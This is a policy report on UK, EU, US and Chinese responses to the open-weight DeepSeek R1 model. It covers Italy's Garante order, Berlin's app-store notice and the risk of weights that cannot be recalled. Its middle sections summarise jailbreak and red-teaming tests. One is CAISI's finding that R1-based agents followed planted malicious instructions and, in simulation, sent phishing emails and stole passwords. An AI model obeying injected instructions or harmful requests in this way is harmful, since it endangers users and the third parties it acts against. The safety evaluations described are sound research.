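# How the UK, the EU and China responded to DeepSeek R1, and what it shows about who is responsible for frontier AI risk

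## What DeepSeek released, and what a government could act on

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, released the language model DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025. The model came close to the best American systems on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. A week later the company's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. Over the following months, data-protection authorities in the European Union, ministers and a testing institute in the United Kingdom, and party and state bodies in China responded. They acted under different laws and often on different things, because "DeepSeek" could mean the company, its phone app, a flow of personal data or the model files that people had downloaded.

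### The release, December 2024 to January 2025

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it published in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into many blocks and sends each token to only a few of them, which reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost $5.576 million, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour. The estimate excludes earlier research and trial runs.

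DeepSeek next released a phone app, a free chatbot running on V3. DeepSeek (2025) announced it on 15 January, but the data firm Sensor Tower, cited in Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), dates its release to 10 January. Either way, people already had the app on their phones when R1 appeared.

On 20 January DeepSeek (2025) published R1's code and trained model under the MIT License, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. It added the licence file to R1's page on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, the same day. It also opened paid access for developers, which cost $0.14 to $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* explains that users of the website and the app could reach R1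 by switching on a "Deep Thinking" mode.

DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American store on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, lost close to $600 billion in market value that day, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). Its share price fell by 17% (Fortune, 2025). Many investors had believed that building a leading model took many billions of dollars, and DeepSeek claimed to have built one for a fraction of that. President Trump said DeepSeek's popularity should be a "wake-up call" to American industry about competition.

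### A reasoning model with open weights

*Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on constructing new model variants, defines a reasoning model as one that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, when it answers a question. It counts six models that DeepSeek had released on the V3 design by the middle of 2025. R1 was therefore one of a series, and any government that studied it would also have had its successors to consider.

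*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained V3's base model to reason. The team gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check, and collected 16 attempts at each. Simple rules scored each attempt on whether the result was correct and whether the reasoning was kept between two markers. Training then adjusted the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the average for their problem more likely. The model was given no examples of how to reason, but its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check and revise its own steps. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1. R1 scored within a point of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on a 2024 American mathematics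 competition.

Guo and colleagues put the cost of this added stage at $294,000 in chip rental, about a twentieth of the figure for V3. The base model cost far more, and DeepSeek had already released it for free in December.

DeepSeek released the weights in both cases. These are the model's trained parameters, and anyone who loads them into suitable software has a working model. *Challenging US dominance* (Bômont and Rühlig, 2025), a brief for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, calls R1 "open-weight" rather than fully open-source because DeepSeek kept back its complete training data and code. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a public register that grades models for openness, also finds the pretraining data undocumented. So outsiders, including regulators and rival developers, can run R1, alter it and publish the altered version, but cannot inspect its full training data.

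### The app, the API and the weights

DeepSeek released R1 in three forms, and a government has different means of acting on each. The app and website give users DeepSeek's own chatbot. The API (application programming interface) is a paid service that lets other companies' software send questions to DeepSeek's servers and receive answers. The weights are the model's downloadable files.

| Form | Where the model runs | What a state can do | What continues regardless |
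|---|---|---|---|
| App and website | DeepSeek's servers | Block the service, fine the company, order it to stop processing personal data, ban the app from official devices | The weights, and every product that other companies build on them |
| API | DeepSeek's servers, behind another company's product | Make the same orders against DeepSeek, and tell public bodies not to buy products that depend on it | The weights, and copies that other companies host |
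| Weights | Any computer with enough memory | Test the model, set duties for companies that host it or sell access to it, ask a public library to remove the files | Every copy that someone has already made |

The app is the easiest part of the release for a government to act on. It has a known operator and a published privacy policy, and it collects data on people whom existing law protects. *DeepSeek*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that the policy placed users' data in China and did not mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Data-protection authorities could therefore open a case within days, without knowing how R1 worked.

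Banning the app from official devices is simpler still, because the government is acting as an employer and does not have to prove anything against the company. Bômont and Rühlig name Australia, India, Italy and Taiwan among the governments that did this. Such a ban protects government information, but private citizens can still use the app.

Use of DeepSeek's API is hard to see, because someone who uses a translation tool or a customer-service bot may have no idea which model it runs on. Blocking DeepSeek's app does not by itself cut off developers' access to the API.

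Anyone who downloads R1's weights has a complete copy of the model. It works without an account or a connection to DeepSeek, and the company cannot switch it off remotely. Nobody keeps a register of who holds a copy. If a court ordered Hugging Face to delete R1's page, new downloads from that page would stop, but existing copies would still work, and the MIT License allows their holders to upload them elsewhere. Blocking the app doesn't affect these copies either, because they don't use the app's servers.

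By the day it released R1, DeepSeek had also transferred the model's abilities to six smaller models through a technique known as distillation. It trained these models, which were built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples produced with R1. 德才 (2025), writing for the Chinese service of the broadcaster DW, quotes Dean Ball, an AI researcher at George Mason University, as saying that the small versions could run on ordinary home computers. Ball expected capable reasoning systems to spread quickly on local hardware, out of sight of any central control, including American export controls.

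The full model's size gives governments some control over its use. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up roughly 671 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want the full version without using DeepSeek's own service will therefore go to a company that hosts it, and a state can give orders to a company. CSIS mentions Microsoft, which began to offer R1 in its Azure cloud, and the German firm Aleph Alpha, which added DeepSeek's models to its range. But a well-funded group can run the model on its own servers, and a government would worry most about such a group when it comes to the gravest kinds of misuse.

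CSIS goes further and argues that a restriction under the GDPR would presumably cover anyone who provides access to R1, including Microsoft. This seems hasty. The complaint that user data go to China concerns DeepSeek's servers, and a copy of R1 running in a European data centre need not send any data to China. A complaint about personal data in the training set could also apply to other companies that host the model, but that would be a separate and harder case, given how little DeepSeek has disclosed about the data.

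The app is the version of R1 that a regulator can most easily block, but it is also better protected than the downloaded model. DeepSeek's service has a safety filter outside the model, which the downloaded files do not include. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords, passes suspicious exchanges to V3 for review, and withdraws answers that break the company's rules. In a safety section that DeepSeek added to a later revision of the paper, with results from April 2025, Guo and colleagues report that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of their test questions without the filter and 8.5% with it. They also acknowledge that anyone who holds the weights can train away the protections inside the model. If a regulator acts on the app alone and users switch to a local copy, they lose the filter.

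Open weights do help governments with testing. A public laboratory can download the model and examine it for as long as it likes, without DeepSeek's permission and without the risk that the company will change the system partway through. It can also remove the safeguards to see how the model behaves without them. A laboratory testing a closed model depends on the developer for that kind of access.

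Once DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, though, no test could stop them from spreading. Preventing that required action before the release, and only China had jurisdiction over DeepSeek's headquarters and staff. European and British authorities could restrict services, set conditions for later models, or prepare for what people might do with R1.

### Which risk, and who owns it

Frontier AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyber-attacks, or loss of human control over the models. Much of the concern about DeepSeek was about other problems. Bômont and Rühlig first discuss privacy, then the suspicion that Chinese security services could access users' data and the censorship of subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. They treat loss of control separately, as a consequence of DeepSeek's ambition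 to build systems that match or exceed human abilities, an ambition they call the most concerning point.

If a French company runs R1's weights on its own machines in Lyon, its users' data stay in France, so the privacy complaint and most of the espionage complaint lapse. But R1 can still give as much help to someone who wants to make a nerve agent, or more if the company has not built a filter. Privacy and espionage risks also fall mainly on the people and offices that use the service, while a weapon or a cyber-attack harms people who may never have heard of it. Deleting the app does not protect them.

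Censorship is harder to classify. Bômont and Rühlig say it applies only to the online version, yet they expect the model itself to partly reflect the political setting in which DeepSeek trained it. A flaw deliberately planted in the weights would also be in every copy. The categories can also share a mechanism. The rules behind DeepSeek's filter forbid advice on weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, and also require answers to comply with local policies and laws and not to create "extreme social division". An official who orders a company to strengthen such a filter may want to prevent misuse, censor speech, or both.

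In risk management, the owner of a risk is the person who must answer for it. For a government, that means a named public body with the duty to act on the risk, the legal power to do so, and the technical capacity to judge when action is needed. A privacy regulator, for example, may have strong powers but no duty concerning chemical weapons. A laboratory may have scientists who can find a dangerous capability but no power to do more than publish the finding. Governments often deliberately have one agency investigate and another give orders. This can work well if a rule obliges the second to respond to the first, but without such a rule, a correct warning may lead to no action.

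Classifying any government action on DeepSeek requires asking who acted, under what power, against what (the app, the data or the model itself), over which risk, and with what effect. When Italy blocked DeepSeek, its data-protection authority, the Garante, acted under privacy law against the app and its handling of personal data, over a privacy risk. CSIS reports that the Garante found DeepSeek's answers to its questions "totally insufficient" and cut off access within days. The model's weights stayed on Hugging Face, and people in Italy could download them as easily as before.

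## How dangerous R1 was

If R1 could not have helped anyone cause large-scale harm, a government that took no action on its weights did not overlook a serious risk. Security companies, academics, a rival developer, the US government and DeepSeek itself all tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. Most of them measured how often a model refused harmful requests, and R1 refused very few once testers tried to get around its safeguards. They published much less on whether its answers would have helped an attacker.

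### Refusal and capability

A model helps someone planning a chemical attack, for example, only if it answers their questions and the answers contain something they could not have found elsewhere. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much a model raises someone's chance of success above what they could manage with a search engine and a textbook. A model with no safeguards gives almost no uplift if its answers about nerve agents only repeat an encyclopaedia article. But if a model could get a chemist past the steps where most attempts fail, it would be dangerous even if it refused nine requests in ten, because the chemist would ask again.

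Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is much easier than testing whether it has dangerous capabilities. A tester needs a list of harmful requests and some way to count the answers. To test for dangerous capabilities, a laboratory needs questions whose answers are hard to find, and experts who can tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so a well-funded group would care mainly about what information R1 could provide. Refusals still matter for people who use the model unmodified and for companies that build it into their products.

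### The tests by security companies and academics

The best-known test came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought. They published it on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, and Fortune (2025) covered it. According to Cisco, the researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. For each prompt, an automated program searched for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer a request it should refuse. The program found one for each of the 50, and the researchers had people check the results.

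SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a jailbreak success rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% to 96% for the other models. Capacity reported the 36% figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism reported the 96% figure for Meta's Llama 3.1. In a sample of 50 prompts, 96% is 48, so R1 did two prompts worse than Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from an American company.

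HarmBench also mixes serious requests with minor ones. SecurityWeek lists chemical weapons, cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violations among the benchmark's categories, and a jailbreak counts the same in each. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI Defense, a product that tests models in a similar way, and its report advised businesses to use third-party safeguards.

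Cisco's researchers suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Their test can't establish that, because Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, failed almost as often. V3 is a better comparison because it shares R1's base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and raised the question of whether training a model to reason weakens its safeguards.

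In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers tested R1 on 1,260 unsafe prompts, which a program wrote to cover a balanced range of topics, writing styles and persuasion techniques. R1 answered almost 12% of them unsafely, far below the 100% in Cisco's smaller test. The results probably differ because Cisco's program searched for a jailbreak for each request, while this test used a fixed set of prompts. Someone who simply asked R1 for something harmful would usually not get it, but they probably would if they kept trying to get around its safeguards. The researchers found R1 less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini and the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also judged its unsafe answers to be more severe than o3-mini's, though they called that judgement subjective.

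Enkrypt AI, an AI safety and compliance company, published a report on its red-teaming of R1, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses. According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the report found severe ethical and security vulnerabilities. Enkrypt, like Cisco, had a business reason to look for them.

### DeepSeek's own figures

The most detailed refusal results come from DeepSeek's own paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in September 2025, eight months after the company released the model's weights. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added detail on the model's safety in response to the journal's reviewers.

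In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues describe a test of 1,120 questions. They divided harmful content into 28 types, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English. The types include terrorism, drug manufacture and cybercrime, but also discrimination, marital ethics and cheating at school. GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human markers on more than 95% of a sample. The team then repeated the test with jailbreaks taken from a collection of 2,232.

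| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's own level of safety is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. Because DeepSeek had an incentive to present its model favourably, this figure strongly supports what Cisco found.

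Some of the difference may arise because people can use o1 and Claude only through their developers' services, which may have their own filters, whereas R1 without its filter is the bare model. But open weights alone do not explain R1's result, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is also an open-weight model and its rate rose only to 29.7%. V3's rate rose to 36.4%, and the gap between V3 and R1 fits the suspicion that R1's reasoning training weakened the safeguards.

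The team also writes that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the category nearest to frontier risk. The team's figures support this only for DeepSeek's filtered service, which answered 6.6% of those questions unsafely. Without the filter, as in the downloaded version, R1 answered 28.9% unsafely, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench. Without the filter, R1 responded safely to 35% of the requests, against 72.7% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributes the weak result to requests for copyrighted text, because R1 would write out the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song when asked. The share of safe responses rose to 58% when the graders ignored R1's chain of thought and read only the final answer, so the reasoning often contained harmful material that the answer left out.

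None of these figures measures uplift. GPT-4o checked whether an answer broke the safety rules, so a recipe that would never work counted as unsafe, just like one that would.

### What the tests showed about capability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most alarming claim about what DeepSeek's models could do. One of Anthropic's national security tests checks whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that is not on Google and is hard to find in textbooks. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), an interview published on 5 February, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

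He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might be later in 2025 or in 2026. He gave no scores and did not name the DeepSeek model. The test covers a dangerous capability, but he described the result as a lack of refusals, so it is unclear how much of the model's output was correct or useful.

Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing at the time for tighter American controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to make DeepSeek sound threatening. His statement that the models were not yet dangerous went against those interests, which makes it more credible than the claim about blocks.

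In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues also warn that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more practical to carry out. They do not measure this effect. Explosives can kill many people, but the debate about frontier risk centres on biological and chemical weapons, which the warning doesn't cover.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* showed that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on two smaller models, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The practical danger was limited, since anyone could already download those two models and alter them.

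The US government published its test results for DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, the revised R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

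CAISI's findings on safeguards were similar to Cisco's. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the revised version of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The revision had not fixed the problem, even though CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The two models scored about the same on science and general knowledge, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models were therefore furthest behind in hacking, a central frontier risk, and close to level in the knowledge a biologist or chemist would use. But a good score on a science exam is weak evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon.

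CAISI built agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. Whoever deploys such an agent bears most of that risk. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, which raises a concern about propaganda.

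The Department of Commerce had a stake in the result of the comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful and, as MeriTalk noted, cautioned that the results were preliminary. The comparison also set R1 against American models released months later.

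These tests leave little doubt that R1's safeguards were weak, but they do not show that R1 could have helped anyone build a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a cyber-attack that was otherwise beyond them. R1 may have lacked the ability, as Amodei's remark suggests, or the testers may not have looked hard enough, since none of them published a study of how much R1 would add to what an attacker could already do. So governments in early 2025 had no proof of an emergency, but they had good reason to run their own capability tests and to decide what they would do if a later open-weight model failed one.

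### The gap since R1

DeepSeek has since released stronger models. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI used a method from exam statistics that treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. A model's chance of solving a task rises as its ability increases relative to the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The American model closest in ability to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

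DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Some of the benchmarks were also not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on their answers.

The lag varied widely by subject. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. It scored 90% on a test of graduate-level science, against 96% for GPT-5.5. The eight-month average may therefore overstate how long a dangerous biology capability would take to reach an open-weight model, and understate it for hacking.

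For a government, the lag is a rough measure of warning time. If an American company finds that its newest model gives real help with a weapon, it can add safeguards and monitor who uses the model. By CAISI's estimate, a Chinese model of similar ability may be available to download about eight months later, without those controls.

The warning time may already be shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers an open-weight model that another Chinese company released on 16 June. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those are gaps of about six and four months.

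In the same assessment, CAISI separated safeguards from capability more carefully than most tests of R1 had. It measured both whether the model answered and how much relevant detail the answer contained, because a jailbroken model may reply without saying anything useful. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy.

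NIST has since renamed CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current remit, which includes testing "adversary" systems for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. The centre can make voluntary agreements with developers and publish its findings, but the remit mentions no power to restrict a model.

Amodei's emphasis has changed as models have improved. In February 2025 he told Schneider that a model's power mattered far more than whether its weights were open. The Decoder reports that he has more recently argued that powerful open-weight models are riskier than closed ones because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them. He worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to build.

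## European data-protection orders, inquiries and device bans

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Cisco's researchers published their jailbreak test of R1 a day later, so the Garante acted before most outsiders knew how weak the model's safeguards were. Its case did not depend on those safeguards because it was about what DeepSeek did with users' data. Over the following year, other European authorities pursued the same complaint or acted over the chatbot's false answers and the risk of Chinese espionage.

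### The Italian order

The lawyer D'Ottavio writes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that Altroconsumo, a leading Italian consumer organisation, complained to the Garante about DeepSeek in late January. On 28 January the Garante sent questions to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and its Beijing subsidiary, and gave them 20 days to answer. According to its press release that day, *IA* (2025), the Garante asked which personal data the companies collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what information they had used to train the AI system and, if they had gathered personal data from the web, how they had informed the people concerned. Only the questions about training concerned the model as well as the chatbot.

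The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante checked these claims on 30 January and reported the results in its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on large-scale cyber-attacks, but existing users could still log in.

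The Garante had to establish that EU law covered companies in China. Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. The Garante held that DeepSeek "unquestionably" did so in Italy, but gave little reasoning. Under the GDPR's preamble, a website being accessible in the EU is not enough to count as an offer, though using a local language is one sign that a company is seeking customers there. The Garante faulted DeepSeek for publishing its privacy policy only in English, but that does not help show that the company was seeking Italian users. The app's availability in Italian app stores until that week was better evidence.

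The Garante found breaches of seven articles of the GDPR and of the chapter on users' rights.

| GDPR provision | What a company must do | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperate with the authority | The reply left the main questions unanswered |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Explain clearly how it uses personal data | The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English |
| Article 6 | Have a legal basis for each use | The policy did not give one for each use |
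| Article 32 | Keep the data secure | DeepSeek stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires |
| Article 27 | Appoint a representative in the EU in writing | DeepSeek had appointed nobody |
| Chapter III | Let users exercise rights such as access and erasure | Users lacked the information they needed to do so |

The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation" on processing, including a ban. Its order took effect immediately. The Garante warned the companies that disobeying could bring a criminal penalty under Italian law and a fine under the GDPR, which can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

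### Whether the limitation was temporary

Accounts disagree on whether the order is temporary. D'Ottavio calls the limitation definitive, while datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* calls it a temporary ban. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy authorities coordinate their work, called it a "provisional measure" in the minutes of its *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025).

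The Garante used the term "definitive limitation" and gave no end date. But it imposed the limitation urgently, before finishing its investigation, and reserved the right to decide differently at the end. Legally, the limitation therefore lasts until the Garante or a court changes it. D'Ottavio reads it similarly, as a ban that holds until the companies have dealt with every problem the investigation raises.

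The Garante issued a provisional order but did not invoke Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows an authority to take urgent provisional measures for up to three months. A measure under that article would have lapsed by the end of April 2025.

### What the order changed

The Garante announced in the headline of its 30 January press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that it "blocks DeepSeek". The order bound only the two companies. The Garante gave no instructions to Apple, Google or Italian internet providers, so the block depended on DeepSeek complying with the order.

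DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app when the Garante issued the order, probably because of the Garante's letter of 28 January, since the app disappeared within two days of it. The order added a ban on the rest of the service, above all the website, but there is good evidence that the website kept working. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, records in a decision on a separate case that its officials put questions to the chatbot in Italian on 10 December 2025 and received answers (AGCM, 2025). The decision does not explain how they connected. But DeepSeek was promising the AGCM at the time that it would show Italian terms of use to visitors with Italian internet addresses, which would have been pointless if people in Italy could not reach the site.

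The Garante limited the order to processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service", so it does not affect copies of R1 that other companies run themselves.

### Why every national authority could act

A company with a headquarters in the EU deals mainly with the privacy authority of the country where it is based. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, for example, leads on TikTok for the whole of Europe because the company has its main European establishment there (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Other authorities take their concerns to the Irish authority, which coordinates its decisions with them.

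DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China. It therefore had no lead authority, and each national authority could use its full powers over the company's activities in that authority's country. The Garante could issue an order two days after its first letter because it did not have to wait for another country's authority or submit a draft to anyone.

The same rule weakened enforcement, because an Italian order covers only people in Italy and no other authority has to follow it. When the Irish authority decides a case against TikTok, the company has premises, staff and money within reach of an Irish court. DeepSeek could face about thirty authorities at once, but none of them had much power to enforce a decision against it. The GDPR requires companies like DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, partly so that authorities have someone to deal with, but DeepSeek had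 not done so.

### The inquiries in other countries

Authorities in France, the Netherlands and Belgium also questioned DeepSeek about its data collection, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek under scrutiny by European regulators*. The French authority, the CNIL, wanted to understand how the AI system worked and what it meant for users' privacy, according to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to the company in late January 2025 to ask about its handling of Irish users' data. These inquiries did not restrict the service, so DeepSeek could go on offering its app in all four countries. None of the four authorities appears to have published a decision against it since.

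The national authorities discussed DeepSeek at the EDPB's meeting on 11 February 2025. The minutes record only one concrete measure, the Garante's order, and note that other authorities were "looking into the matter". One authority mentioned that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had filed several complaints about transfers of personal data to companies in China. Another argued that developing AI does not in principle conflict with the GDPR.

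The members widened the work of their ChatGPT task force, set up in April 2023, to cover the enforcement of privacy law against AI services in general, and made it the forum for coordination on DeepSeek. They also decided to form a quick response team for urgent cases, without limiting any authority's power to act alone. A spokesperson said after the meeting that several authorities had begun actions and that more might follow, according to The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025).

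The EDPB could help authorities share what they learned, but a common order against DeepSeek was not available. Berlin's authority was the next to act publicly, more than four months later, and it used a different method from the Garante's.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

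Kamp relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires a company to provide its own safeguards when it sends personal data to a country outside the EU that the European Commission has not found to protect data adequately. The Commission has made no such finding for China. Kamp said that DeepSeek had not shown convincingly that German users' data received equivalent protection in China, where the authorities have extensive rights of access to companies' data and users have no effective legal remedy. She also made a stronger case than the Garante that DeepSeek was offering its service to local people, since the app had a German description in both stores and could be used in German.

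GDPR breaches normally lead to fines, and an app-store block would have been new, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, The Edge Singapore (2025) reported. She turned instead to two companies that, unlike DeepSeek, have European subsidiaries.

Kamp notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It requires platforms to let anyone report content they consider illegal, and to decide on each report promptly. A platform does not have to agree with a report, but it can become liable if it knowingly leaves illegal content up. Kamp's notice had the authority of an official finding, but it was not an order to Apple or Google. The DSA has a separate procedure for orders from national authorities,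 which she did not use.

Some lawyers doubted that the notice had a sound legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls the use of Article 16 "shaky" and argues that the GDPR's chapter on transfers abroad does not apply to the case. The usual argument against applying that chapter is that a transfer requires one organisation to pass data to another. Someone in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it straight to the company, which is not a transfer under the EDPB's guidelines. Kamp's statement that DeepSeek passed the data on to other Chinese companies that process it may answer this objection. The Garante had avoided the problem by treating storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure, which applies however the data got there.

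Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that both stores still offered the app in August 2025, that Google had said it did not intend to remove it, and that Apple had not replied to the commissioner. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, heads its chapter on the case with the words "requested blocking", which suggests that the stores had still not acted by the end of that year.

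If Apple and Google had agreed, new users in Germany would have had to use DeepSeek's website instead. Neither the notice nor Kamp's argument about data transfers applied to R1's weights.

### False answers and the Italian competition authority

The AGCM enforces both consumer and competition law in Italy. On 2 April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the inaccurate or invented statements that AI models produce. It made the case public in June. At that point DeepSeek's only warnings in the chatbot were short notices in English that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only".

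DeepSeek treated the AGCM quite differently from the Garante. According to the AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), Fieldfisher, a law firm in Milan, submitted DeepSeek's proposals in September. DeepSeek also asked to see the case file and attended a hearing. One likely reason for the change is that DeepSeek could easily settle the AGCM's complaint by adding a few lines of Italian to a website, without changing where it kept its users' data.

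DeepSeek offered to place a permanent notice in Italian below the box where users type, a second on the registration page, and a third inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also offered to translate its terms of use into Italian, which the AGCM described as the first national adaptation of the site. On 16 December 2025 the AGCM made these promises binding, with no time limit, and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the promises. If it does not, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and after repeated breaches can suspend its business for up to 30 days.

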